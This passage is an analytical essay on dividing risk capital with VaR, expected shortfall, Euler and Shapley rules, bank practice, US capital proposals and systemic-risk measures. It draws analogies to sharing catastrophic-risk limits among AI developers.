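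VaR shares are harder to estimate. A's share of the 99% VaR is its average loss in years when the bank loses exactly 11.6, and a simulation will normally contain no such year. If the bank used the single closest year instead, its estimate would have a standard error of about 2.4, compared with a true share of 4.2, because A's loss varies that much even when the total is 11.6. Simulating a million years would not reduce this error, because the bank would still use only one of them. Tasche explains that this is why VaR needs kernel smoothing, while plain averaging works for expected shortfall.

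Kernel smoothing takes a weighted average over all the scenarios and gives the most weight to those with a total loss close to VaR. If $L_k$ is the total loss in scenario $k$ and $L_{A,k}$ is A's part of it, the estimate is

$$K_A\approx\frac{\sum_k w_k\,L_{A,k}}{\sum_k w_k},\qquad w_k=\varphi\!\left(\frac{L_k-\mathrm{VaR}}{b}\right),$$

where $\varphi$ is a bell curve and $b$ sets its width. A common rule of thumb gives a width of about 0.7 here. The estimate is then about as precise as an average over 135 scenarios, and the typical error falls from 2.4 to 0.2. A wider curve would bring in more scenarios, but they would be less like a loss of 11.6. The smoothed shares also fail to add up exactly. For A and B they sum to about 11.5 instead of 11.6, and some banks would simply rescale them.

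Yamai and Yoshiba (2002), in *Comparative Analyses of Expected Shortfall and Value-at-Risk*, a Bank of Japan study, found that expected shortfall is easy to decompose and VaR is not. They also found that estimating total expected shortfall as accurately as total VaR requires a larger sample. The extreme losses that expected shortfall averages are few in any sample. Danielsson and Zhou (2015), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, also found VaR more accurate, though forecasts of both were extremely uncertain in small samples. *Uncertainty Comparison Between Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* reports that 99% VaR beats 97.5% expected shortfall when losses have heavier tails. So VaR is often easier to estimate as a total but harder to divide. However, according to Tasche, Yamai and Yoshiba found the estimated Euler shares of both measures "very volatile".

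Ordinary simulation is very inefficient for rare catastrophes. An event with a yearly probability of one in 10,000 occurs on average once in 10,000 simulated years, and in 37% of simulations of that length it never occurs. Estimating its probability to within about 10% takes roughly a million simulated years.

### Getting more tail scenarios

Importance sampling makes bad outcomes more frequent in the simulation than in the model, then gives each of them a smaller weight to compensate. Markov chain Monte Carlo starts from a scenario with a total loss equal to VaR and repeatedly changes the losses on two positions by offsetting amounts, which keeps the total the same. A rule for accepting or rejecting each change keeps the scenarios in the right proportions, so every scenario can be used to estimate the VaR shares.

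Holden compared these methods on a portfolio of 90 assets in three groups of 30. The assets within a group are identical and should receive equal shares, so the spread of their 30 estimates measures the error. The table shows the share of one asset from each group, with one standard deviation of error. The total VaR is about 6.3.

| | Plain simulation | Importance sampling | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|---|
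| Scenarios simulated | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Scenarios used for the shares | about 3,200 | about 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Asset in low-risk group | 0.038 ± 0.018 | 0.042 ± 0.016 | 0.038 ± 0.027 |
| Asset in middle group | 0.064 ± 0.021 | 0.065 ± 0.016 | 0.066 ± 0.029 |
| Asset in high-risk group | 0.109 ± 0.019 | 0.108 ± 0.021 | 0.109 ± 0.026 |

Even after a million plain simulations, the error in a low-risk asset's share is nearly half of the share itself. The error for the whole group of 30 low-risk assets is only about 9%, because the individual errors partly cancel. A bank can therefore trust the shares of a few large business lines more than those of single positions.

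Holden suggests that importance sampling may be 10 times as efficient as plain simulation, and the Markov chain 100 times. Those figures come from counting usable scenarios, and the errors in the table don't support them. Importance sampling barely improved the precision. The Markov chain had larger errors but needed only about a tenth of the computation, which makes it perhaps five times as efficient. It probably falls short of 100 times because each step changes only two of the 90 assets, so any one asset usually stays the same from one scenario to the next. Holden did not tune either method, and both could probably do better.

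### Small changes that move all the capital

Sampling error is not the only source of instability. In Holden's example of perverse VaR shares, one asset loses 200 and another loses 100, each with a probability of 0.75%, and the asset that loses 100 receives all the capital. The probability of any loss is about 1.5%, so the 99% VaR is above zero. The probability of losing more than the smaller amount is only 0.75%, so VaR stops there. If the bank scales the assets by $u_1$ and $u_2$, the total is therefore

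$$\mathrm{VaR}_{0.99}=\min\{200u_1,\;100u_2\}.$$

This is 100 at full size. Shrinking the second asset by a tenth lowers it to 90, while shrinking the first by a tenth leaves it at 100. Holden's paper mistakenly swaps the two assets here, and so recommends shrinking the first.

If the bank raises the confidence level from 99% to 99.3%, VaR jumps to 200 and the whole allocation moves to the first asset. The same happens at 99% if the bank revises the first asset's loss probability from 0.75% to 1.1%. Raising the confidence level also changes the expected shortfall shares, but gradually, from 150 and 26 to 200 and 1.

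Holden imagines a manager exploiting this by promising to give money to charity whenever an asset fails. With the assets the right way round, the manager of the second asset could promise to give away 101. That asset would then lose 201, the first asset's 200 would become the smaller loss, and the second manager's capital would fall from 100 to zero. The bank's VaR would double, and the first asset's manager would be charged for all of it.

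A second example looks similar but needs the opposite response. A bank holds three units of one asset and one unit of another. Per unit, the second asset gains whatever the first loses, but loses twice whatever the first gains. If the first asset's results are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the stand-alone 99% VaRs are 2.3 for a unit of the first and 4.7 for the second. The second asset nevertheless receives a capital credit of 2.3, while the three units of the first are charged 7.0. Holden warns against correcting these shares, because the second asset really does protect the bank. Stand-alone risks aren't enough to tell this case from the previous one, so the bank has to know how the losses combine.

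In Holden's third example, the best weight for the first asset is 30% under VaR and 70% under expected shortfall. The assets' stand-alone figures help explain the difference. Both have an expected profit of 0.2 and a one in ten chance of a loss, but the second asset's losses have a much heavier tail. At the 99% level, the second asset has a VaR of 5.5, compared with 6.5 for the first, and an expected shortfall of 17.2, compared with 11.3. It therefore looks safer under VaR but more dangerous under expected shortfall. Mixing the measures misled the bank because the second asset's manager was charged for extreme losses that the total did not include.

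### A trading book with 24 desks

Scaringi and Bianchetti tested the rules at Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank, on a realistic trading book with hundreds of thousands of instruments. The book has four main desks, which divide into 12 smaller ones and then into 24. (The paper's text once puts the last number at 48, but its list of desks has 24 entries, and its count of 8,388,608 possible groups for each desk is correct only for 24.)

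The total was the sum of two 99% VaRs, one from the latest 250 trading days and one from 250 days of market stress. The worst 1% of 250 days is two or three days, so each share is estimated from very little data.

The exact Shapley shares took 24,576 risk calculations for 12 desks and would have taken about 201 million for 24, so Scaringi and Bianchetti sampled the orders in which desks join the bank. They drew 5,000 random orders and paired each with its reverse, which is called antithetic sampling. These 5,000 pairs require about 240,000 calculations for 24 desks. A desk that joins early in one order joins late in its reverse, which evens out its contributions. If there are only two desks, a single pair gives the exact Shapley shares.

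The sampling errors were too small to see on the paper's charts, but they measure only the effect of using 10,000 orders instead of all of them. They don't include the error from using 250 days, which would remain even if the bank calculated every order.

Scaringi and Bianchetti also estimated Euler shares with kernel smoothing and with a formula based on covariances. Both sets of shares were far from those of the other rules, and they acknowledge that neither closely approximates the true Euler shares. In a simpler test with normal losses and a million scenarios, the two estimates agreed. The gaps in the trading book are therefore evidence against these approximations with so few days of data, but little evidence about the Euler rule itself.

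A more basic difference between the rules is that the Euler rule can give a line a negative share where the Shapley rule gives it a positive one. In one of the simpler tests, five lines have equal stand-alone risk. Four have correlations of 0.3 with each other, and the fifth has a correlation of −0.3 with each of them. The fifth line's Shapley share is about 5% of the total, while its exact Euler share is −3%. The negative share is a capital credit, not an estimation error. The Shapley share is positive because the line adds risk when it joins first.

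In the trading book, one of the four main desks had a very small negative Shapley share, and negative shares were more common among the smaller desks. One of the paper's remedies replaces each negative share with its absolute value and then rescales all the shares. Shares of 60, 50 and −10 would become 50, 41.7 and 8.3. Positive shares are easier to report, but this method charges a desk for reducing the bank's risk, and the more the desk reduces it, the larger the charge. The other remedy sets negative shares to zero, which at least doesn't penalise a desk for reducing risk.

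Scaringi and Bianchetti preferred the Shapley rule partly because it was stable and practical to compute in these tests, which is a good reason to use it for reporting. They did not test the main argument for the Euler rule, that a bank would earn more for its risk if it expanded or shrank its desks according to the shares.

### Losses of a catastrophe reinsurer

Disaster reinsurance losses resemble catastrophic AI losses more than trading losses do. One reinsurer, which covers other insurers against disasters, gave researchers 50,000 simulated scenarios for its business. The researchers grouped the business into four lines: earthquake, storm and flood, fire and crop, and terror and casualty. Storm and flood made up $135 million of the $188 million in expected losses.

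The researchers applied a wide range of allocation methods and found that most of the results lay along a single curve. Division by expected loss was at one end, and methods that consider only the most extreme scenarios were at the other. For this firm, the methods differed mainly in how much weight they put on the tail.

The first of two stability tests deleted 1,000 arbitrary scenarios, which should hardly change the shares. With most methods, the shares moved by at most about a quarter of a percentage point, but VaR shares calculated from a single scenario changed drastically. Kernel smoothing made the VaR shares stable.

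Next, they replaced the five worst scenarios with copies of the sixth worst. Under some methods that concentrate on the tail, including that of Myers and Read, shares moved by as much as four percentage points. Expected shortfall was much less sensitive. At the 99% level it averages over 500 scenarios, so five of them have limited influence unless their losses are enormous. Sensitivity to the five worst scenarios matters because the firm has the least evidence about them.

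The choice of measure also affected prices. If expenses were 30% of expected losses, VaR implied a higher profit margin on earthquake cover than on storm and flood cover, while the other measures generally implied the reverse.

### Errors that more simulation cannot remove

All of these tests start from a given set of losses. They can measure how sensitive the shares are to the sample, the confidence level or the rule, and how much computation each rule needs. None of them can show whether the loss model is true, because every simulated scenario comes from that model.

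Errors in the model's inputs can be large. *The Effects of Estimation Error on Measures of Portfolio Credit Risk* found that when a credit model's inputs have realistic errors, losses with an estimated probability of 0.3% may really have a probability of 1%. Embrechts, Puccetti and colleagues (2014), in *An Academic Response to Basel 3.5*, quote a former employee of the British bank HBOS on a more extreme case. An outside adviser had estimated that an event would happen once in 100,000 years. The bank thought this too optimistic and submitted a figure of once in 10,000 years. The event happened a year and a half later.

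Even a bank that knew each line's losses perfectly could be badly wrong about the total. Embrechts, Puccetti and Rüschendorf (2013), in *Model uncertainty and VaR aggregation*, developed a way to calculate the lowest and highest possible VaR when nobody knows how the lines' losses depend on each other. Suppose that each line loses more than $x$ with probability $1/(1+x)^2$, a heavy-tailed distribution. Its stand-alone 99% VaR is 9. For $d$ such lines, the general formula in the 2014 paper reduces to

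$$\text{highest VaR}_\alpha=2\sqrt{\frac{d(d-1)}{1-\alpha}}-d.$$

| 99% level | 8 lines | 56 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible VaR | 9 | 46 |
| Sum of stand-alone VaRs | 72 | 504 |
| Highest possible VaR | 142 | 1,054 |

With eight lines, the highest possible VaR is almost 16 times the lowest and about twice the sum of the stand-alone VaRs. That sum is the bank's VaR if all the lines have their worst years together, their second-worst years together, and so on. VaR is highest when the bank has a disaster in exactly 1% of years and each disaster combines one line's extreme loss with milder losses in other lines, so that even the smallest disaster is large.

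Expected shortfall has a simpler upper limit, because it is subadditive. Each line's 99% expected shortfall is 19, so the total for eight lines is at most 152. Like the additive limits on probability in the previous section, this limit holds whatever the dependence between lines, but it ignores any diversification benefit.

*Robust risk aggregation with neural networks* (2018) describes such bounds as "impractically far apart" in real applications. Researchers have narrowed them by adding partial information, such as the variance of the total or a few common factors behind the losses. Variance alone doesn't help much. If a bank knew only that its losses averaged zero with a standard deviation of 5, an inequality that Tasche gives would limit its 99% VaR to 49.7, compared with 11.6 if the losses were normally distributed. In a study of market stress, Yamai and Yoshiba found that the usual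 risk measures, VaR and expected shortfall, may both overlook dependence among extreme losses, though expected shortfall does so less.

The shares are as uncertain as the dependence between the developers' events. In the earlier example where each AI catastrophe kills one million people, developer X's share of the 99% expected shortfall nearly tripled, and equalled Y's, when the two developers' events were nested instead of independent. Even the conclusion that Y should have the larger share therefore depends on the joint distribution. A regulator could repeat the calculation for several plausible joint distributions and see which conclusions hold under all of them.

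## What surveys and supervisors found in banks

The numerical tests took the loss model as given, but supervisors wanted to know how banks built their models and whether anyone could tell if the models were right. For its 2009 survey, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision reviewed practice at large banks, using documents from banks and supervisors as well as industry surveys. Banks had grown comfortable with economic capital and used it for more decisions, but their methods of adding risks together were crude, and they could rarely check the results.

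### From comparing business lines to setting the total

Banks first developed economic capital to compare business lines, and for that purpose it only has to be right in relative terms. If a bank overstates the risk of every line by half, each line's return on capital falls by a third and the ranking stays the same. Later, banks also used economic capital to decide how much capital the whole bank needed. An error that affects every line equally then leaves the bank with far too much capital or far too little.

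The total depends heavily on the confidence level, which large banks usually choose to match the credit rating they want. In a 2007 industry survey that the Committee cites, banks aiming for an AA rating equated that rating with yearly failure probabilities ranging from 0.02% to 0.07%. Moving from 0.07% to 0.02% raises VaR by about 11% if losses are normally distributed, but from 37 to 70 for the heavy-tailed losses in the example from Embrechts and colleagues.

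A higher confidence level also gives concentrated exposures a larger share of the capital. Some banks therefore used a lower level to judge their business lines than to set total capital, because they thought managers could learn too little about ordinary business from extreme events.

Banks commonly used economic capital in budgeting and in pricing loans, though they sometimes overrode the calculated price to keep a valued customer. Only 25% of the banks in the 2007 survey used it for mergers and acquisitions. Managers seemed to care most about the calculation when it affected their pay, but setting pay ranked low among its uses. Tasche proved that the Euler rule signals which parts of a bank to grow, but those signals can improve a bank only if its managers have a reason to follow them.

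### How banks added up their risks

Most banks measured each type of risk separately and then combined the results. The simplest method was to add them, and a variant deducted a fixed percentage for diversification. More than 60% of banks in the 2007 survey used a covariance matrix, which extends the formula for lines A and B to several risks, with a correlation for each pair. Fewer than 20% used simulation. The fullest simulations model the common causes of loss, such as a recession, and their effects across the whole bank.

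Ideally, a bank would estimate the correlations from its own historical data. Many had too little, especially on operational risk, so they relied on their risk officers' judgment, market price indices or consultants' figures. To be cautious, banks often rounded the correlations up, for example to the next multiple of 0.25.

Suppose a bank estimates a correlation of 0.3 between A and B and rounds it up to 0.5. With standard deviation as the risk measure, the total rises 7%, from 5.67 to 6.08, while A's Euler share rises only from 39% to 41% of the total. A rough correlation may therefore be good enough for dividing capital even if it is too rough for setting the total. This does not hold for every kind of dependence, as the nested AI catastrophes showed.

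Banks also had to reconcile trading risk, which they measured over days, with loan risk, which they measured over a year. They usually converted trading risk to a yearly figure by multiplying it by the square root of the number of periods in the year. A ten-day VaR of €10 million becomes €50 million for a year of 250 trading days, which contains 25 such periods. This conversion is correct for normally distributed losses if each period's result is independent of the last, but in a crisis several bad fortnights can come in a row.

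Most banks estimated a diversification benefit of between 10% and 30%, and 40% of them put it between 15% and 20%. Deutsche Bank's 14% for 2025 is within the wider range. Academic estimates ran from about 10% to more than 40%, depending on the method, the data and the confidence level. Many supervisors doubted the banks' figures and refused to count the benefit towards capital requirements. The Joint Forum's *Trends in risk integration and aggregation* (2003), a survey of 31 firms by banking, securities and insurance supervisors, had already found that regulators gave less credit for diversification than the firms' models did, partly because data were limited.

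Even a plain sum of risks, which allows nothing for diversification, can understate the total, as the foreign-currency loan in the first section showed. A hedge can fail in a similar way. Suppose a bank would lose €10 million in a market crash but has a contract with another firm that would then pay it €10 million. The bank records no market risk, and perhaps €1 million for the chance that the other firm defaults in ordinary times. If the crash also bankrupts that firm, the bank loses the full €10 million, ten times the total it recorded.

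### Few ways to check the total

A bank can test a daily VaR against its actual losses. At the 99% level, losses should exceed VaR on two or three of the 250 trading days in a year, so ten such days would be strong evidence against the model. But a bank that calculates yearly economic capital at 99.97% should expect losses to exceed it only once in about 3,300 years. The Committee found that comparing forecasts with outcomes was not yet a key part of how banks checked economic capital.

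Other checks could show whether a model ranked exposures sensibly and responded to the right causes of loss, but they gave only weak evidence about total risk. Many banks compared their models with other firms' models, which can reveal an outlier but not an error that all the models share.

In 2006 two industry associations, the IACPM and ISDA, ran several credit models on the same test portfolio and got significantly different amounts of economic capital. When the models counted only defaults, most of the difference came from how they treated unpaid interest. When the models also counted falls in the value of loans that had not defaulted, about a quarter of the difference came from assumptions about correlation. Changing the mix of industries or countries in the portfolio could double the economic capital.

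Errors in the assumed shape of losses could be just as serious. According to research cited by the Committee, wrongly assuming normal distributions can understate economic capital by 22% to 86%. Banks often bought their models from outside firms and did not always understand the models' assumptions.

The Committee advised banks to focus on sound estimates of stand-alone risks and on stress tests of the whole bank. It also advised supervisors not to rely too much on the total a model produced. Both recommendations put less weight on the diversification benefit, the part of the calculation that allocation rules divide.

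### Correlations under stress, 2007 to 2009

The survey began well before the market turmoil of August 2007, and the Committee did not assess how economic capital models performed during that turmoil. The Committee warned that correlations might not stay stable under stress. One study it cites found that defaults by US companies between 1979 and 2004 clustered more than the observable causes could explain. Some banks responded by using correlations from periods of stress, or even setting correlations to 1.

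The financial crisis showed how much can depend on this choice. In an invented pool of 100 home loans, each loan has a 5% chance of default, and an investor loses money only if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about one in 50 million. If the loans all default together or not at all, the chance is one in 20, although the expected number of defaults is still five.

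The Swiss bank UBS held large positions of this kind, known as super senior because other investors bore the first losses. For many of them, UBS bought protection against only a further 2% to 4% of losses, then treated them as fully hedged. It lost $18.7 billion on US mortgage-related positions in 2007, according to its 2008 report to shareholders, and super senior positions accounted for a large part of that. The case does not test the Euler rule, but if a bank's model assigns almost no risk to a position, the position's Euler share will also be almost zero, and the business line can keep expanding it with almost no additional capital.

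### What banks divide today

Banks now have both economic capital and regulatory capital to divide. Economic capital comes from a bank's own models, while regulatory capital depends largely on risk-weighted assets. A bank calculates risk-weighted assets by multiplying each exposure by a percentage that reflects its riskiness, then holds capital equal to a fraction of the result. If the requirement is 10%, a $1 million loan with a 50% weight needs $50,000 of capital. Under a standard table of weights, the charge for each exposure doesn't depend on what else the bank holds, so the charges add up to the total without an allocation rule.

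Deutsche Bank still uses economic capital, as the first section described. In its annual reports from the early 2020s, JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, described a method that relied more on regulation. It divided equity among its businesses based on their risk-weighted assets, the surcharge for systemically important banks and simulated losses in a severe downturn. This makes sense if a bank's regulatory requirement is stricter than its own, because regulatory capital then limits its growth. A business line that uses a lot of regulatory capital leaves less for the others, even if that line is safe according to the bank's own models.

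Under the international rules for trading books, which supervisors rewrote after the crisis, a bank with approval to use its own models bases the main part of its capital charge on 97.5% expected shortfall, calibrated to a period of market stress. The bank calculates this once for the whole book, with full credit for diversification. It then repeats the calculation separately for five classes of risk (interest rates, credit spreads, shares, currencies and commodities) and adds the five results. The charge is based on the average of the two totals, so the bank receives only half of the diversification benefit between classes.

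If the independent lines A and B were two such classes, their stand-alone expected shortfalls would be 7.0 and 9.4, which sum to 16.4. Together they have an expected shortfall of 11.7, so the charge would be 14.0. The Euler rule still works, because both totals are homogeneous of degree one. Each line's share is halfway between its stand-alone risk and its ordinary Euler share:

| | Stand-alone | Euler share, full credit | Euler share, half credit |
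|---|---|---|---|
| Line A | 7.0 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Line B | 9.4 | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Total | 16.4 | 11.7 | 14.0 |

The halving is a compromise, not an estimate of how the classes move together. It limits the damage from a wrong correlation, but it also makes banks hold capital against some risk that diversification removes, which weakens their incentive to hold offsetting positions.

### The US proposals of March 2026

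The largest US banks currently calculate their capital ratios twice, once with internal models and once with a standard method, and must satisfy both. On March 19, 2026, US regulators proposed a new method for these banks. Gayed (2026), in the investor newsletter *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, reports that a single set of capital ratios would replace the two calculations. According to the law firm analysis *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (Mayer Brown, 2026), the new method would use a more detailed standard table for credit risk, a formula without internal models for operational risk, and a "more restrictive hybrid approach" for trading.

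The new rules would apply to global systemically important banks and to other banks with at least $700 billion in assets or $75 billion in cross-border activity. They govern regulatory capital, so a bank could still use its own models to divide economic capital among its business lines.

The regulators presented the changes as overdue. The Federal Reserve's *Open Board Meeting Transcript* (2026) records opening remarks on March 19 that almost two decades had passed since the crisis and that some of the rules that followed it "may warrant recalibration". Mayer Brown expects the proposals to make requirements more sensitive to risk, even though they rely less on models. Most ordinary mortgages now have a single risk weight of 50%. Under the proposal for the largest banks, a mortgage that does not depend on rental income would have a risk weight of 20% if the loan is at most half of the property's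 value, and 70% if the loan exceeds that value.

A 2023 proposal to raise capital requirements significantly failed after resistance from banks, Congress and some of the Federal Reserve's own governors. The 2026 version would lower them slightly, and one governor voted against it. The main capital requirement for the largest banks would fall by about 2.4%, which Mayer Brown breaks down into a 1.4% increase from the new method and a 3.8% decrease from a smaller surcharge for systemically important banks. A critic who worries about thinner capital therefore has more reason to object to the smaller surcharge than to the loss of internal models.

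The models still have an advantage over a standard table, which can distinguish a safe mortgage from a risky one, but not a loan that offsets the rest of the bank's portfolio from one that adds to a dangerous concentration. The case against the models is strongest for operational risk, where the 2009 survey found that data were scarce and covered only short periods. The proposed formula also has flaws. Mayer Brown points out that it would not let banks subtract the costs associated with credit card fees from the fee income, though it allows this for some other services, so a card business could look riskier than it is.

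The rules were not yet final in early December 2026. On December 1, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a vote by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*, Reuters). Gayed gives the date of the vote as December 10.

### Why the method is workable inside a bank

Despite these weaknesses, banks have kept using economic capital, partly because each bank has a single management that can act on the shares. If the Euler shares show that A should grow and B should shrink, head office can move capital from B to A, and the shareholders receive the combined result. The Committee found that some banks kept each line to its original allocation for the whole budget period, while others moved capital during the year. In the 2007 industry survey, central departments did about 80% of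 the work on economic capital.

Separate firms do not have this arrangement. If a regulator's calculation showed that one AI developer should shrink so that another could grow, the first would lose business and the second would have no reason to compensate it.

A bank can also use money as a common unit for its risks. The firms in the Joint Forum survey that favoured economic capital wanted to compare activities as different as insurance and trading. Others were sceptical of reducing every risk to one number, and the Joint Forum thought it unlikely that any firm would base important decisions mechanically on such a number.

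Banks left some risks out of the calculation. They typically allocated no capital to the risk of running short of cash, relying on internal controls and emergency funding plans. They often assessed the risk to their reputation without a quantitative model. A business line's share of capital can therefore be small either because the line is safe or because the bank cannot measure its risks.

Frequent data make it easier to correct mistakes. Trading desks often update VaR daily, according to the Joint Forum, so a bank can notice within weeks that a desk is losing more than its model predicts. But in 2009 most banks calculated their total economic capital only monthly or quarterly, because much of the work was manual and data quality was a concern. In a 2005 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey, 59% of respondents named unreliable data as an obstacle to using economic capital, 62% named risks that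 were hard to quantify, and only 14% named a lack of support from senior management.

Banks also have a margin for error, and some set their capital at about 120% to 140% of the regulatory minimum. If one line loses more than its share, the bank can draw on that margin or on capital allocated to other lines, since all of it is available to pay any loss. The bank can also raise new capital, cut its dividend or sell assets, although the Committee noted that banks seldom considered what might stop them from doing so in a crisis. These measures work because money can replace lost money. After a catastrophe that killed a million people, such a reserve could pay compensation but could not reverse the harm.

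Supervisors can also reject a bank's diversification estimates, require more capital than its own models imply and test it against scenarios it did not choose. In the United States, the results of the Federal Reserve's stress test help determine how much capital large banks must hold. On September 30, 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised changes to make the test more transparent and the resulting requirements less volatile. Greater transparency lets banks and the public challenge the supervisor's assumptions, but also makes it easier for banks to arrange their business to suit the test.

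## Studies that divide system-wide risk among separate banks

Banks divide their own risk among their business lines. After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, economists used the same methods to divide the risk of a whole banking system among separate banks. This is the closest financial parallel to dividing catastrophic risk among AI developers, because the banks are rivals with no common management and much of the harm from a crisis falls on outsiders, who lose their jobs or cannot borrow.

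### A tax on each bank's part in a crisis

Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues start from this harm to outsiders in *Measuring Systemic Risk* (2010). In their model, a crisis happens when the banks' combined capital falls below a fraction $z$ of their combined assets. Each further euro of missing capital then costs the economy a fixed amount. A bank that fails while the others have plenty of capital does no such harm. Their example is Barings, a British bank that collapsed in 1995 without disrupting the financial system.

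A bank's systemic expected shortfall (SES) is the amount of capital it is expected to lack in a crisis:

$$\mathrm{SES}_i=E[z a_i-w_i\mid W<zA].$$

Here $a_i$ is bank $i$'s assets and $w_i$ its capital after losses, while $A$ and $W$ are the totals for all banks. Suppose two banks have assets of €100 billion each and $z$ is 8%, so the system needs €16 billion of capital. In the only possible crisis, the first bank has €2 billion left and the second €7 billion. Their shortfalls are €6 billion and €1 billion, which add up to the system's shortfall of €7 billion. If the second bank had €15 billion left instead, the system would have €17 billion and there would be no crisis.

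Acharya and colleagues prove that a tax can make banks take this harm into account. One part of the tax covers the expected cost of government guarantees on the bank's own debt. The other part is the probability of a crisis multiplied by the cost to the economy of each missing euro and by the bank's SES. If the probability is 2% and each missing euro costs the economy €3, this part comes to €360 million for the first bank and €60 million for the second, leaving aside an adjustment for the cost of raising capital. A regulator needs to know the probability of a crisis and each bank's losses in one, but not what investments each bank could have made.

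### Marginal expected shortfall

Crises are too rare to show directly what each bank would lose, so Acharya and colleagues use ordinary bad days. A bank's marginal expected shortfall (MES) is its average loss, as a percentage of its share price, on the worst 5% of days for the system. If $y_i$ is the bank's weight in the system, $r_i$ its return and $R$ the system's return, then

$$\mathrm{MES}_i=-E[r_i\mid R\le-\mathrm{VaR}]=\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{ES}}{\partial y_i},\qquad \mathrm{ES}=\sum_i y_i\,\mathrm{MES}_i.$$

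This is the expected shortfall formula for business lines, with banks in place of lines. A bank's weight times its MES is its Euler share of the whole system's expected shortfall.

To get from bad days to a crisis, they assume that extreme losses follow a power law, under which losses grow by a constant factor each time their probability falls by a constant factor. If a crisis-sized shock has probability $p$ and $\zeta$ describes how quickly extreme losses become rarer, MES has to be multiplied by

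$$k=\left(\frac{5\%}{p}\right)^{1/\zeta}.$$

With $\zeta=3$ and a shock that occurs on one trading day in ten years, $k$ is about 5. A bank that loses 3% on an ordinary bad day would lose about 15% in the larger shock. This calculation leaves out most of the costs of financial distress, which do not show up on ordinary bad days. Those costs are likely to be highest for banks with high leverage, meaning large assets relative to their capital, so under the theory leverage should matter as well as MES.

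### How well it predicted the losses of 2007 to 2009

Acharya and colleagues tested this on 102 US financial firms, each worth more than $5 billion in June 2007. They calculated each firm's MES from its share prices on the stock market's worst days over the previous year, and compared it with the firm's share return from July 2007 to December 2008. The average firm lost almost half its value. The table shows how much of the variation in returns each measure explained, after allowing for the type of firm and the number of variables.

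| Measure before the crisis | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Firm's own expected shortfall | 0% |
| Beta (average sensitivity to the market) | 3.6% |
| MES | 6.7% |
| Size (logarithm of assets) | 18.5% |
| Leverage | 24.3% |
| MES and leverage | 27.3% |

MES predicted crisis losses better than the usual measures of a firm's own risk, but leverage accounted for most of the predictive power, and even size was a better predictor than MES. Bear Stearns, the first large firm to collapse, ranked third by MES and first by leverage. Freddie Mac, a mortgage company that the government rescued, ranked only 61st by MES but had very high leverage. An exchange operator with hardly any debt had the highest MES. When Acharya and colleagues combined the two measures, the top five firms were Bear Stearns, Freddie Mac, Fannie Mae, Lehman Brothers and Merrill Lynch, all of which failed or needed a rescue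 or a buyer. However, they chose the weights to fit the crisis losses, so nobody could have calculated that ranking in June 2007.

The result also depended on when the data ended. MES was no longer a statistically significant predictor when the year of data ended in April 2007 instead of June, though giving recent days more weight made it significant again. The worst 5% of trading days in a year is only about 12 days, so sampling error is large. If a firm's returns on those days have a firm-specific standard deviation of one percentage point, its MES has a standard error of about 0.28 points. The typical difference between firms is 0.62 points, so the error is nearly half as large.

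A second test used the US government's stress test of early 2009, which required ten large banks to raise $74.6 billion. Among 18 of the tested banks, MES explained 32% of the variation in the shortfalls that examiners found. When calculated with data from before Lehman's failure in September 2008, it explained 18%.

A bank's marginal expected shortfall (MES) is a percentage of its value, whereas its Euler share also depends on its size. Bear Stearns, the first firm to collapse, accounted for only 1.2% of the 102 firms' combined losses on bad days before the crisis, compared with 8.8% for Citigroup. A regulator that looked only for the largest shares would have overlooked Bear Stearns.

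### CoVaR

Adrian and Brunnermeier, in *CoVaR*, reverse the question. MES measures what a bank loses when the system is in trouble, while CoVaR measures the system's risk when the bank is in trouble. Their main measure, ΔCoVaR, is the system's VaR when bank $i$'s loss is at its own VaR, minus the system's VaR when the bank has a median result:

$$\Delta\mathrm{CoVaR}_i=\mathrm{VaR}(L\mid L_i=\mathrm{VaR}_i)-\mathrm{VaR}(L\mid L_i=\text{median}).$$

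For normally distributed losses at the 99% level, a bank's ΔCoVaR equals 2.33 times the standard deviation of the system's loss times the bank's correlation with the system. If lines A and B were separate, independent banks, their correlations with the system would be 0.6 and 0.8, and their ΔCoVaRs would be 7.0 and 9.3. These sum to 16.3, which exceeds the system's VaR of 11.6. If the correlation between the banks were 0.5, their ΔCoVaRs would sum to 24.4 and the system's VaR would be 14.2.

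The ΔCoVaR figures need not add up to the total, because each one assumes distress at a different bank. If two banks always fail together, ΔCoVaR attributes the same system-wide loss to both. Adrian and Brunnermeier also calculate a version that multiplies the system's percentage loss by the bank's size. If A and B had equal market values, that version would give 3.5 and 4.7, which together fall short of the total.

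Double counting has an advantage when banks are alike. If a large bank splits into ten identical copies, each copy has the same percentage ΔCoVaR as the original, because all ten get into trouble together. Adrian and Brunnermeier describe such banks as "systemic as a herd". The same would be true of ten AI developers whose models shared one flaw. Each could look harmless when measured by its with-without contribution, but all ten would have a high ΔCoVaR. A regulator would have to rescale the ΔCoVaR figures before using them as shares of a limit.

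Adrian and Brunnermeier also object that measures based on current share prices look lowest in calm periods, when banks are building up risk. They therefore estimate a forward-looking version of ΔCoVaR from characteristics such as size, leverage and reliance on short-term borrowing. Using data on 1,823 US financial firms from 1971 to 2013, they found that the forward-looking version's value at the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of ΔCoVaR during the crisis. However, they tested it against ΔCoVaR, their own measure, rather than against the damage each bank caused.

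### Exposure or contribution

Acharya and colleagues prefer MES because it compares all banks in the same event, a crisis, whereas ΔCoVaR uses a different event for each bank. They point out that, under certain assumptions, ΔCoVaR treats two firms as equally dangerous if they have the same correlation with the market, even if one is far more volatile. Adrian and Brunnermeier reply that a venture capital firm would probably suffer in a crisis, but its own troubles would hardly threaten the system, so a measure of exposure such as MES would overstate the threat it poses.

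The two measures can therefore rank two banks in opposite orders. Suppose bank P's share price has a daily standard deviation of 1% and a correlation of 0.9 with the system, while bank Q's has a standard deviation of 4% and a correlation of 0.5. If returns are normal, MES is proportional to the correlation times the standard deviation, so Q's MES is more than twice P's. ΔCoVaR as a percentage is proportional to the correlation alone, so Q's ΔCoVaR is only slightly more than half of P's.

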